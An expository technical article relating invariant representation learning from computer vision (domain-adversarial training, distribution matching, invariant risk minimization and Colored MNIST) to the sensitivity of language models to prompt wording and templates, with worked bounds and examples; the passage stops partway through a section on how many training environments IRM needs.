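# Lessons from invariant representation learning for language model prompt robustness

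## Prompt sensitivity and three meanings of invariance

A language model takes a text, called a prompt, and produces a continuation. Two prompts can ask for the same thing in different words or with a different layout, and models often answer them differently. Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's output or score varies across such prompts. A user may therefore get a wrong answer because of an unlucky choice of words. Prompt sensitivity also makes it harder for researchers to compare models, since every benchmark score depends on the prompt as well as the model.

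Computer vision researchers faced a similar problem earlier. A classifier that works well on scans from one hospital may fail on scans from another because the machines, settings and patients differ. Since about 2015, researchers have tried to train neural networks whose internal vectors are unaffected by such irrelevant variation, which is called invariant representation learning. They have developed several families of methods and documented well how these methods fail. How much of what they learned applies to prompts depends partly on what "invariant" means, and vision researchers use the word in at least three senses.

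### One question in several templates

A prompt template is the fixed wording and layout into which each task item is inserted. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) gives a clear example from COPA, a test in which a model picks the more plausible cause or effect of an event. In the example, a man received a parking ticket, and the candidate causes are that he parallel parked on the street and that the parking meter expired. The model chose the expired meter with the wording "Select the most plausible cause", but chose the parallel parking with "What's the best option?" and "Help me pick the more plausible option". It answered correctly with four of the seven templates.

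The model was Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta that Sadrieh had already trained on a mixture of templates. Sadrieh picked the items for their high variance, so the case illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how common it is. It also shows that there may be no single bad template to avoid. On six such items, the model did best with "Select the most plausible cause" (or "effect"), one of seven wordings, and got five right. It missed the item about a couple who got engaged, predicting that they would take some time apart. With three of the other wordings, it answered that item correctly.

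### How large the effect is

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent measurement of prompt sensitivity. They altered questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the correct answers, using typos, stray characters around the prompt, paraphrases and similar changes. For each type of change, they recorded the drop in accuracy from the original prompt to the worst variant. Claude Opus 4.5 lost only 0.38 points on average to paraphrases, but 6.49 to typos and other word-level noise. GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, lost 5.66 points to paraphrases and 9.32 to word-level noise. Llama 3.1 8B lost nothing to paraphrases but 21.61 points to padding characters.

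So "prompt sensitivity" isn't really one quantity, because a model can be stable under rewording but fragile under changes of format. The paraphrase figures may also overstate robustness. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and as Romanou and colleagues point out, a model's rewording may standardize the language and make a question easier. Both commercial models date from 2025, and their successors may behave differently.

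The same work separates hard questions from unstable ones. Let $Y$ be 1 when the model answers correctly and 0 otherwise, let $D$ be the item and $P$ the version of the prompt. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\big) + \mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\big].$$

The first term is large when the model reliably solves some items and reliably fails others. The second is large when the model gets the same item right with some prompts and wrong with others. For some models, the second term was up to half of the total. This share is an upper bound on the effect of the prompt, because Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once and could not subtract the randomness of the model's output.

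Some of the prompt sensitivity in older measurements comes from the scoring. Many benchmarks compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer options and ignore its written reply. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Gemma-2 this way on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, with 12 prompt templates. Accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When a second language model judged the written replies instead, the standard deviation fell to 0.005.

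Sensitivity to prompt changes also depends on the answer format. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) appended a single word to each question. When the model could reply with only one token (a word or piece of a word), an irrelevant word such as "banana" cut the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 59.1% to 45.9%. When it could write a free-form answer, accuracy fell from 79.4% to 77.7%. Across all seven models, the free-form effects were smaller and mostly not statistically significant. Because the study added words rather than paraphrasing the questions, it is better evidence about answer formats than about rewording.

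In some settings the average score hardly changes between prompts. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave GPT-5 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test under three prompts: the bare question, a long instruction with an expert persona, and an order to reply with a single letter. The scores were 98.8, 98.6 and 98.6%, so close to the ceiling that they had little room to vary. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, also found that high scores went with low variation over 12,000 instructions in eleven versions each, although some versions added unrelated context or ambiguity. But the ceiling can't fully explain Ku's results, because a 7-billion-parameter model scored 56.7, 57.9 and 56.6% under the same three prompts, with ample room to move in either direction.

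An average score can stay stable across prompts while individual answers change. Hua and colleagues had people check the replies to 50 questions per benchmark. For Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, correctness was the same under all 12 templates for 86% of the questions. The other 14% flipped at least once, but the standard deviation of the overall score was half a percentage point because gains on some questions offset losses on others. Across all six benchmarks, 73% of questions were fully stable.

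Sadrieh puts this in terms of two gaps. Write $s_{j,l}$ for the score on item $j$ under template $l$, and take averages over the items:

$$\max_l \operatorname{avg}_j s_{j,l} - \min_l \operatorname{avg}_j s_{j,l} \;\le\; \operatorname{avg}_j \big(\max_l s_{j,l} - \min_l s_{j,l}\big).$$

The left side is the difference between the best and the worst template for the whole benchmark. The right side uses each item's own best and worst template, and the two sides are equal only if the same templates are best and worst for every item. In Sadrieh's experiments, an average of 54% of the item-level gap came from this interaction between template and item. Choosing one good template for every item would therefore remove only part of the problem, which is a reason to look for a remedy in training.

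### Cows, camels and environments

In a standard example from computer vision, photographs usually show cows on grass and camels on sand. A network trained on these photographs to distinguish the animals may learn to rely on the color of the ground as well as the animal's shape, and then label a cow on a beach as a camel.

Several terms come with this example. An environment, or domain, is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one camera, one hospital or one photo collection. Suppose there are two collections, each with as many cows as camels. In the first, 90% of the animals stand on their usual ground, and in the second 80%. Ordinary training pools the two and minimizes the average error over all the photographs. This is empirical risk minimization, or ERM:

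$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big),$$

where $x_i$ is a photograph, $y_i$ its label, $f$ the network and $\ell$ a measure of error. If the collections are equally large, a rule that looks only at the ground is right on 85% of the pooled photographs. Nothing in the formula discourages the network from using it, and where the animal is blurred or half hidden, the ground lowers the error.

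The ground is a spurious feature: it predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Testing on more photographs from the same two collections would not expose the mistake. That takes an out-of-distribution test, on data from an environment that did not appear in training, for instance a set of photographs in which the cows stand on beaches. (Colored MNIST, a set of tinted handwritten digits, recreates the situation in the laboratory.)

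Invariant learning methods mostly act on an intermediate stage of a network's computation. The network first computes a vector $\Phi(x)$, called the representation, from the input $x$. An output rule $w$ then turns this vector into an answer, so that $f(x) = w(\Phi(x))$. If $\Phi$ kept the shape of the animal and dropped the ground, no output rule could misclassify the animal because it was standing on a beach. It is hard to state this goal in a form that a training procedure can use when nobody has labeled which part of the image is ground.

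### Three kinds of invariance

**Distribution matching** requires the representations to have the same overall distribution in every environment. For any two environments $e$ and $e'$,

$$P_e\big(\Phi(X)\big) = P_{e'}\big(\Phi(X)\big).$$

Someone who saw only the vectors from the two photo collections, as two clouds of points, could not tell which cloud came from which collection. This condition applies to each cloud as a whole, and it does not involve labels or determine which photograph maps to which point.

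An **invariant predictor** brings the labels in. Here the same output rule on top of the representation must be optimal in every environment:

$$w \in \arg\min_{w'} R_e(w' \circ \Phi) \quad \text{for every } e,$$

where $R_e$ is the average error in environment $e$. Suppose that the rule outputs a probability and that the error measure rewards accurate probabilities. In the first collection an animal on grass is a cow with probability 0.9, and in the second with probability 0.8. A representation that holds only the ground therefore needs a different rule in each collection, and the condition excludes it. The link between shape and label is the same in both, so a representation of shape passes. The vectors themselves may still differ from one environment to the next, as long as the best way of reading them does not.

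The strictest demand on individual items is **pairwise invariance**. If $x$ and $x'$ are two versions of the same item, then

$$\Phi(x) = \Phi(x').$$

Under strict invariance, a photograph and its mirror image should get the same vector. A weaker form requires only the same output, $f(x) = f(x')$. In practice, researchers accept approximate equality and add a consistency loss to the training objective, which penalizes differences between the model's results for the two versions.

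Current language models seem to be far from strict pairwise invariance. According to *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026), templates influence a model's logits, the raw scores behind its next-token probabilities, more than the questions do. This doesn't necessarily change the answer, because the scores can shift a lot without changing order.

None of the three conditions makes a model useful by itself. A network that maps every input to the same vector satisfies the first and third but has learned nothing, so the methods combine an invariance condition with ordinary training on the labels. They differ in which condition they use and how they trade it against accuracy.

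### From images to prompts

The comparison between the two fields rests on three correspondences.

| In vision | In prompting | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Image domain | Prompt template | Photographs from one camera; questions that end with "Select the most plausible cause" |
| Label | Correct answer | "Cow"; "the parking meter expired" |
| Image transformation | Paraphrase | Mirroring a photograph; rewording a question |

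A template fits two rows of this table. It is an environment when seen as a collection of prompts with a common wording, and a transformation when seen as an operation on a single item. In vision, environments and transformations are usually different things. A researcher can mirror or crop any photograph, but no operation turns one hospital's archive into the archive another hospital would have made of the same patients. Natural image domains also contain different items. The cows on grass and the cows on beaches are different animals, in different poses and light, and perhaps in different numbers.

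The main limit of the analogy is that a prompt designer can write the same item in every template. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) build their training data this way in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*. They treat a template as a function from an item to a prompt and an expected response, and apply each of a dataset's templates to every item in the dataset.

This should make the prompt problem easier. The designer of the prompts knows what ought to stay constant for each item, whereas a learner in vision has to infer it from differences between whole collections. If every item appears equally often in every template, each template also has the same mix of correct answers, so the choice of template cannot become a clue to the answer the way grass is a clue to "cow". New environments are also easy to create, since a person or another model can write more templates in an afternoon, whereas a new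 hospital is hard to find.

When items are paired across templates, one kind of invariance implies the other two. Suppose the same items go into templates A and B with the same correct answers, and $\Phi$ gives both versions of each item the same vector. The distribution of vectors is then the same under both templates. The combinations of vector and answer are also the same, so a rule that is optimal for A is optimal for B. The converse does not hold. A representation could place the parking-ticket item at one point and the engagement item at another under template A, and swap them under template B. The distributions would still match, but a rule that picked the right option for both items under A would pick the wrong one for both under B.

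The advantage has limits. Two templates may require differently worded responses, so their targets can't be paired. For ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another, Sadrieh found that only 8 of 15 templates had the same expected response for every item. More seriously, the argument covers only the templates in the training set, and users write their own. Pairing also doesn't remove clues inside the items. If the correct option tends to be longer, this is true in every template, and a model that relies on length can be perfectly consistent across all of them. Such a regularity is a spurious invariance, meaning that it holds across all the training environments but isn't the one the designer wanted.

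The easier problem is still unsolved in practice. Sadrieh and Štefánik had every item available in every template, but after robustness training they still found a gap of 40 to 57% of performance between the best and worst prompts on kinds of task that the training had not included.

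## Domain-adversarial training and why matching distributions is not enough

Domain-adversarial training is the best-known method of distribution matching. It addresses a common problem in which a model has to work in two domains but only one has labels. For example, one hospital has thousands of scans with diagnoses, while a second has scans but no diagnoses. The labeled domain is called the source and the unlabeled one the target. For prompts, the source might be a set of terse questions with known answers, and the target a log of chatty questions without known answers.

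### How the method works

In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) built a network with a feature extractor, a label predictor and a domain classifier. The feature extractor computes the vector $\Phi(x)$, which goes to both of the other parts. The label predictor is the output rule $w$, and the domain classifier $c$ estimates whether the input came from the source or the target. Training the domain classifier requires no diagnoses or answers, because the researcher knows which collection each input came from.

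After each batch of examples, the training procedure computes the gradient, which is how the error would change with each weight in the network, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. In domain-adversarial training, half of each batch comes from the source and half from the target. The procedure uses the label predictor's error on the source half to update the label predictor and the extractor in the usual way. It uses the domain classifier's error on the whole batch to update the domain classifier, which gets better at telling the domains apart. The gradient of the domain classifier's error then reaches the extractor through a gradient reversal layer, which leaves the vectors unchanged on the forward pass and flips the sign of the gradient on the backward pass. The extractor's weights therefore shift in the direction that makes the domain classifier worse.

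The whole procedure looks for a solution of

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\;\max_{c}\;\; L_{\text{label}}(w\circ\Phi)\;-\;\alpha\,L_{\text{domain}}(c\circ\Phi),$$

where $L_{\text{label}}$ is the average label loss on the source, $L_{\text{domain}}$ is the domain classifier's average loss on both domains, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the matching. Ganin and colleagues raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 during training, because the domain classifier's signal is noisy at first. If the domain classifier ends up guessing, the two clouds of vectors match as far as that classifier can detect.

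In one of the original experiments, the source data was MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on plain backgrounds, and the target data was the same kind of digits blended into patches of color photographs. A network trained on the source alone got 52% of the target digits right. Domain-adversarial training raised this to 77%, compared with 96% for a network trained on labeled target digits. It didn't help when the source was MNIST and the target was photographed house numbers, where accuracy stayed near 25%.

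### The bound behind the method

The method comes from a theorem that Shai Ben-David and colleagues developed in papers of 2006 and 2010. Without its correction for finite samples, it reads

$$R_T(f) \;\le\; R_S(f) + d(S,T) + \lambda^*.$$

$R_T(f)$ and $R_S(f)$ are the error rates of the classifier $f$ on the target and the source. Any two classifiers that the network could express disagree with each other at some rate in each domain. The distance $d(S,T)$ is the largest difference between those two rates over all pairs of classifiers. The last term, $\lambda^*$, is the smallest combined error on source and target that any single classifier can reach.

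To prove the bound, let $f^*$ be the rule that reaches $\lambda^*$. On the target, the error rate of $f$ is at most the error rate of $f^*$ plus the rate at which $f$ and $f^*$ disagree. This disagreement rate exceeds the one on the source by at most $d$, and the one on the source is at most $R_S(f) + R_S(f^*)$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

Training can lower the source error directly. It can also lower the distance, because a domain classifier with error rate $\varepsilon$ gives an estimate of a closely related distance, $2(1-2\varepsilon)$, which falls to 0 when the classifier does no better than chance. But nobody can compute $\lambda^*$ without target labels, so the method relies on $\lambda^*$ being small and staying small as the representation changes.

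### Perfect alignment with the labels reversed

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which matching distributions fails completely. Each input is a single number $x$. Source inputs are spread evenly from $-1$ to $0$ and labelled 1 above $-1/2$. Target inputs are spread evenly from $1$ to $2$ and labelled 1 below $3/2$. The rule "1 between $-1/2$ and $3/2$, otherwise 0" is right on both domains, so $\lambda^*$ starts at 0.

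Now let the representation slide the two domains on top of each other:

$$\Phi(x) = \begin{cases} x+1 & \text{for } x \le 0,\\ x-1 & \text{for } x > 0.\end{cases}$$

Both domains now spread evenly from 0 to 1, and no domain classifier can do better than chance. But source points with label 1 lie above $1/2$, while target points with label 1 lie below it. Whatever a rule outputs at a given point is right for one domain and wrong for the other, so for every label predictor

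$$R_S + R_T = 1.$$

A predictor with no errors on the source gets every target input wrong. The Ben-David bound still holds because $\lambda^*$ has risen from 0 to 1, but it now only limits the target error to at most 1, which is true of any predictor.

If $\Phi$ reflected the target with $2-x$ instead of shifting it with $x-1$, the domains would match just as well and the labels would agree. Both maps reach the same value of the training objective, and without target labels nothing in that objective favors the correct one.

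### When the label proportions differ

In this example both domains have equal shares of the two labels, and a better representation exists. With unequal shares, every perfectly matched representation causes errors. The theorem of Zhao and colleagues is

$$R_S + R_T \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(d_{JS}(Y_S, Y_T) - d_{JS}(Z_S, Z_T)\Big)^2,$$

which applies when the first distance is at least as large as the second. Here $Y$ stands for the labels and $Z$ for the representations in each domain, and $d_{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance between two distributions, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The better the representations match, the higher the floor under the combined error.

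A prompt example shows why. Suppose a company wants to detect which incoming prompts are about code. Of the terse prompts, 90% are about code, and of the chatty ones 10%. The representations match perfectly across the two styles. Since the classifier works only from the representation, it must call the same share $q$ of prompts "code" in both groups. The true share among terse prompts is 0.9, so the error rate there is at least $|0.9 - q|$. Among chatty prompts it is at least $|q - 0.1|$. Therefore

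$$R_{\text{terse}} + R_{\text{chatty}} \;\ge\; |0.9 - q| + |q - 0.1| \;\ge\; 0.8.$$

With $q = 0.9$, the classifier may get every terse prompt right, but it mislabels at least 80% of the chatty ones. With $q = 0.5$, it mislabels at least 40% of each group. Simply labeling every terse prompt "code" and every chatty one "not code" would be wrong on only 10% of each. Perfect matching is therefore worse here than relying on the spurious feature it was supposed to remove.

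*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves this inequality for any two groups. The paper is about fairness, where the groups are people and the aim is to make a classifier's decisions independent of attributes such as race or gender. The inequality is sharper than the Jensen–Shannon version, which gives a lower bound of only about 0.27 on the combined error in the prompt example. If both styles had the same share of code prompts, both bounds would be zero. The lower bound also shrinks when the matching is incomplete. If the share of prompts the classifier labels "code" differs by $\delta$ between the two groups, the same arithmetic gives $0.8 - \delta$.

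Losses of this kind appear in training runs. Zhao and colleagues trained domain-adversarial networks on four pairs of digit datasets with different label proportions. Target accuracy peaked within about ten iterations and then slowly declined, while source accuracy kept rising. That fits the theorem, but a late decline can have other causes. Ganin and colleagues had seen a slight decline in their experiments on small photo datasets, and it became much more apparent when they switched off the domain classifier.

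Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, ran a cleaner test in which only the label proportions changed. The source was MNIST, and the target was MNIST with progressively more digits removed. Ordinary training should do well here, because every digit in the target also occurs in the source. Domain-adversarial training did steadily worse as more digits were removed. They then froze the learned representation and trained a new label predictor on target labels, which did almost as well as a network trained fully on the target. So the representation still contained the digit's identity, but the predictor trained on the source misclassified the target images.

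### Information that the representation discards

A representation can also discard information needed to classify the target data. Johansson and colleagues give an example with two numerical features, which can be restated using the cows and camels. Suppose that every cow in the source stands on grass and every camel on sand, while in the target every cow stands on sand and every camel on grass. Each collection has as many cows as camels.

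A representation that encodes only the ground has the same distribution in both collections, since half of the photographs in each show grass. The rule "grass means cow" makes no errors on the source photographs but is wrong on every target photograph. A representation that encodes only the animal's shape matches equally well, and it allows correct classification in both collections. The training objective again has the same value for both representations.

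Researchers usually justify domain-invariant methods by assuming that the relation between input and label stays fixed and only the mix of inputs changes. This assumption holds for the whole photographs, since one rule could label both collections correctly. Johansson and colleagues point out that it can still fail for the representation. If the representation keeps the grass but loses the shape of the animal, grass goes with cows in the source and with camels in the target.

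In the Ben-David bound, discarding information can only shrink the distance term, which training can estimate, and can only enlarge $\lambda^*$, which training can't estimate. Lowering the training objective therefore doesn't necessarily lower the bound on the target error. An invertible representation, from which one could recover the input, would preserve the input's relation to the label, but it couldn't make two separate domains overlap. As a compromise, Johansson and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for representations from which a network can't reconstruct the input. They conjecture that this reduces the hidden loss but don't prove it.

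### Matching within each class

The usual reply to these problems is to match the representations separately for each label:

$$P_e\big(\Phi(X) \mid Y = y\big) = P_{e'}\big(\Phi(X) \mid Y = y\big) \quad \text{for every label } y.$$

In the prompt example, terse and chatty prompts about code would share one cloud, and the remaining prompts would share another. The overall distributions of the two styles would still differ, because 90% of the terse prompts but only 10% of the chatty ones are about code. This condition allows a perfect classifier and rules out the reversed labels of the one-dimensional example.

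Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, showed that when the source and target distributions of representations match within each class, the combined error on source and target is at most twice the source error on the worst class. This class-by-class alignment is hard to achieve without target labels, and *Domain Adaptation Using Pseudo Labels* (2024) describes it as apparently intractable in that setting. That paper uses the model's own guesses on the target as substitute labels, after filtering out unreliable ones. Further training can reinforce wrong guesses that pass the filter.

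Another approach, the conditional domain adversarial network (CDAN), gives the domain classifier the predicted class probabilities along with the representation. CDAN is still in use. *Learning from imperfect quantum data via unsupervised domain adaptation with classical shadows* (2026), for example, combines it with a gradient reversal layer. But the theorem about label proportions still applies to CDAN. If the joint distribution of representations and predictions matches across domains, the distribution of predictions matches too, so the label classifier again predicts each label at the same rate in both domains. Tachet des Combes and colleagues extended the lower bound to CDAN for this reason.

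Their remedy is to reweight the source examples so that the source has the same mix of labels as the target. The ratios of target to source label frequencies can be estimated without target labels, from the classifier's confusions on the source and how often it predicts each class on the target. To test this on digits, they cut half of the source classes to 30% of their examples. Domain-adversarial training then reached 83.2% accuracy on the target without reweighting and 94.5% with the true ratios. Estimated ratios raised accuracy by 9.3 points, out of the 11.3 gained with the true ratios. A network without any adaptation reached only 75.7%, so the error that matching forces doesn't always outweigh its benefit.

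Missing labels are less of an obstacle for prompts, because a researcher who fine-tunes a model usually knows the answers. But *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020) shows that even with labels, class-wise matching is insufficient when the relevant features vary within a class and their mix differs between domains. For example, the shape of a handwritten digit depends on who writes it. Among prompts about code, the terse ones might mostly report bugs and the chatty ones mostly ask for explanations. Matching the two groups would push a representation to discard the difference between a bug report and a request for an explanation, which the model needs in order to answer. The paper proposes matching the same object across domains instead, which for prompts means pairwise invariance across templates.

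Matching also has to hold in environments outside the training set. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2021) proves that class-wise matching and perfect training accuracy together guarantee perfect test accuracy, but only if the matching also holds on the test domains. On a version of Colored MNIST, most methods made the training domains indistinguishable, but the unseen domains stayed easy to recognize, and error on them was usually above 80%. The exception was a strong penalty on statistical dependence between representation and domain, which made the matching hold on the unseen domains and reduced test error to 9%.

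On Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from five hospitals, Galstyan and colleagues found a different failure, in which representations of the unseen hospitals became less useful as all the hospitals became harder to tell apart. This also happened in ordinary training, so the cause is uncertain. When they froze a pretrained representation in which the hospitals were easy to tell apart and trained only a classifier on top, the error on the test hospital was 7.7%, compared with 28.7% for an ordinary network trained from scratch. The two networks differed in architecture and pretraining, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of invariance, but it does show that a model can transfer well without it. Ganin and colleagues had reported something similar for product reviews, where an existing preprocessing method helped classifiers transfer even though it made the product categories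 easier to tell apart.

There is a cost even when the labels are known and the matching succeeds. Long, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Classifier for Domain Generalization*, considered representations whose joint distribution with the label is the same in all training domains. They proved that the best achievable training loss, summed over the domains, then rises by at least

$$\sum_i \Big( I(X_i; Y) - \min_j I(X_j; Y) \Big),$$

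where $I(X_i;Y)$, the mutual information, measures how much the inputs of domain $i$ reveal about the label. A matched representation reveals equally much in every domain, so it can reveal no more than the least informative domain allows. If one template cuts off part of the question, matching pulls the complete versions down to its level. The theorem compares the best possible predictors, and with limited data a matched representation might still do better in practice.

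### A prediction for prompts

These results suggest that matching hidden states (the model's internal vectors) across prompt styles should reduce a language model's accuracy when style and content are correlated in the training data. The drop should grow with the correlation and with the strength of the matching. If every item appears in every template, the theorems no longer imply that any error is unavoidable, so the drop should disappear as long as each template contains the whole question.

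This is an inference from theorems about classifiers, and none of the works above tested it on prompts. It also assumes that the answer depends only on the matched states. A language model computes a vector for each token at each layer, and later layers can draw on the vectors of earlier tokens. If the penalty covers only one vector, information about the style can still reach the answer through other vectors, and the loss may be smaller than calculated.

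An experiment could build two training sets from the same pool of items with known answers. The first would put 90% of the code items in terse templates and 90% of the others in chatty ones, and the second would put every item in both. A researcher would fine-tune the same model on each set, with and without a matching penalty, then test it on items that appear equally often in both styles and on items that keep the first set's correlation between item type and style. On the correlated test, the penalty should lower accuracy after training on the first set but not on the second. If accuracy fell equally in both cases, that would suggest a different cause, such as a penalty so strong that it erases content along with style.

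## Invariant risk minimization and the choice of environments

Distribution matching compares how the vectors are distributed. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed comparing how they predict the label instead. In the two photo collections described earlier, grass is a more reliable sign of a cow in one than in the other. That difference suggests that the grass isn't what makes the animal a cow, but ordinary training loses this information by shuffling the collections together. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) keeps them separate and looks for an invariant predictor.

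A small regression problem shows how this differs from distribution matching. Let $X_1$ be a cause of $Y$ and $X_2$ an effect of it:

$$Y = X_1 + \text{noise}, \qquad X_2 = Y + \text{noise of variance } 1.$$

The variance of $X_1$ and of the noise in $Y$ is 10 in the first environment and 20 in the second. A regression of $Y$ on $X_1$ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both. A regression on both variables gives $X_2$ a weight of 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second. Only the rule that uses $X_1$ alone is invariant, and it keeps working if the way $X_2$ depends on $Y$ later changes. But the distribution of $X_1$ differs between the environments, so a method that requires features to have the same distribution in both would wrongly reject $X_1$.

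### The objective and its practical form

IRM is a problem with two levels:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\; \sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad w \in \arg\min_{w'} R_e(w'\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every training environment } e.$$

In invariant risk minimization, the outer level of the optimization minimizes total error over a representation $\Phi$ and an output rule $w$. The inner level requires that no other rule on the same representation have lower error in any environment. Enforcing this exactly would require finding the best rule for each environment again after every change to the representation, which is too slow for a neural network.

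Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced the constraint with a penalty and called the result IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi}\; \sum_e \Big[ R_e(\Phi) + \lambda\, \big\|\nabla_{w\,|\,w=1}\, R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2 \Big].$$

Here $\Phi$ outputs the prediction itself, for example a single score, and $w$ is the number 1, which multiplies the score. The gradient measures how the error in environment $e$ would change if all scores grew or shrank slightly by the same factor. If larger scores would lower the error in one environment and smaller scores would lower it in another, the current rule is optimal in neither, and the penalty is positive. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between average error and invariance.

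The penalty in invariant risk minimization uses one fixed number in place of the whole output rule $w$. A more obvious penalty, the distance between $w$ and the best rule for each environment, is discontinuous at the invariant solution in the regression example. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, for linear predictors and convex losses, the one-number test is as strict as a test with any linear output rule. They left open whether predictors that aren't invariant could also pass it.

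### Colored MNIST

To test IRM, Arjovsky and colleagues made Colored MNIST from handwritten digits. Digits from 0 to 4 get the label 0 and digits from 5 to 9 get the label 1, and then a random 25% of the labels are flipped. Each image is red or green, and the color disagrees with the final label in 20% of the images in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment. A classifier that uses only color is therefore right on 85% of the training images, if the two environments are equally large, but on only 10% of the test images. A classifier that uses only the digit's shape, and recognizes every digit correctly, is right on 75% of the images in all three environments.

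| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on gray images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant predictor | 75% | 75% |

The network trained with IRM had lower training accuracy but came within about six points of the test accuracy of one trained without the colors. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) points out that this comparison favored IRM, because Arjovsky and colleagues chose its settings using results on the test environment as well as the training ones. Kamath and colleagues reran the experiment with random settings and the square loss. IRMv1 still clearly beat ERM in test loss, but the IRMv1 network with the best training objective did notably worse at test than a predictor that always outputs 0. Someone with only the training environments may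 therefore fail to find the good network even when the method can produce it.

### A two-bit version

Kamath and colleagues also reduced Colored MNIST to two bits, which makes the whole problem solvable by hand. The label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The first bit, $X_1$, represents the digit's shape and differs from the label with probability $\alpha$. The second, $X_2$, represents the color and differs from the label with probability $\beta_e$, which depends on the environment. The pair $(\alpha, \beta_e)$ fully specifies an environment. The loss is half the squared difference between output and label, so a predictor that always outputs 0 has a loss of 0.5.

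The original experiment corresponds to training on $(0.25, 0.1)$ and $(0.25, 0.2)$ and testing on $(0.25, 0.9)$. ERM gives a predictor whose sign follows the color, so at test it is wrong 90% of the time and has a loss of 0.985. IRM gives the predictor $0.5\,X_1$, which ignores the color and has a loss of 0.375 in every environment. The practical form of IRM, which uses a single number as the output rule, gives the same predictor, so the method works as intended here.

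Now let the shape be more reliable than the color, with training environments $(0.1, 0.2)$ and $(0.1, 0.25)$ and test environment $(0.1, 0.9)$. All three methods now produce predictors whose sign follows the shape, but the predictors differ in confidence.

| | ERM | True invariant predictor | Practical linear form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of output when shape and color agree | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
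| Size of output when they disagree | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Loss on (0.1, 0.2) | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Loss on (0.1, 0.25) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Test loss on (0.1, 0.9) | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

The practical form depends on color more than ERM does, although its purpose is to remove that dependence. To see why, let $a$ be the size of the output when the bits agree and $b$ the size when they disagree. For the square loss, the penalty is zero in environment $e$ when $\mathbb{E}_e[\Phi^2] = \mathbb{E}_e[\Phi Y]$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ this becomes

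$$a^2(0.9 - 0.8\beta_e) + b^2(0.1 + 0.8\beta_e) = a(0.9 - \beta_e) + b(\beta_e - 0.1).$$

Both sides are linear in $\beta_e$, so a pair $(a,b)$ that satisfies the equation for two values of $\beta_e$ satisfies it for all of them. One solution is $a = b = 0$, and another is $a = b = 0.8$, the true invariant predictor. Two more solutions have $a + b = 1.25$, with outputs 0.956 and 0.294 in either order. The objective selects the solution with the lowest training error, which here is $a = 0.956$ and $b = 0.294$.

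This predictor passes the test because its errors cancel. In the test environment, when shape and color agree, both labels are equally likely, but the output is 0.96. When they disagree, shape gives the correct label about 99% of the time, but the output is only 0.29. Scaling up all the outputs would help in the second case and hurt in the first by the same amount. A free output rule could correct each case separately, so the full IRM constraint excludes this predictor, but a rule that can only multiply every output by the same number can't.

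Adding environments doesn't exclude the predictor that uses color more than the ERM predictor does, since its penalty is zero in all of them either way. More environments help only by changing which solution has the lowest training error, which requires the average $\beta_e$ to be between about 0.29 and 0.71. Increasing $\lambda$ makes the solution worse by moving it smoothly from the ERM predictor to the one that uses color more.

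All three predictors follow the shape, so each classifies 90% of the test cases correctly. The failure is in confidence rather than accuracy. It was also milder in real networks. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on Colored MNIST with these proportions, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss. IRMv1 was more clearly worse than ERM in a network that processed the gray image and the color separately.

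IRM can also fail on finite data. With training environments $(0.25, 0.1)$, $(0.25, 0.2)$ and $(0.25, 0.3)$, both forms of IRM find the right predictor. Kamath and colleagues then shifted these proportions by at most half a percentage point, as sampling noise might. When the constraint was enforced exactly, the practical form then gave only the predictor that always outputs 0. A moderate $\lambda$ avoids this, but there is no known principled way to choose $\lambda$.

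### How many environments are enough

Colored MNIST has one spurious feature and two training environments, but photographs and prompts have many features that might be spurious. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) asked how the number of environments has to grow with the number of spurious features. In their model, each input mixes invariant features, which have the same relation to the label in every environment, with $d_e$ spurious features, which are normally distributed with a mean that depends on both the label and the environment. The learner has unlimited data from each of $E$ environments.

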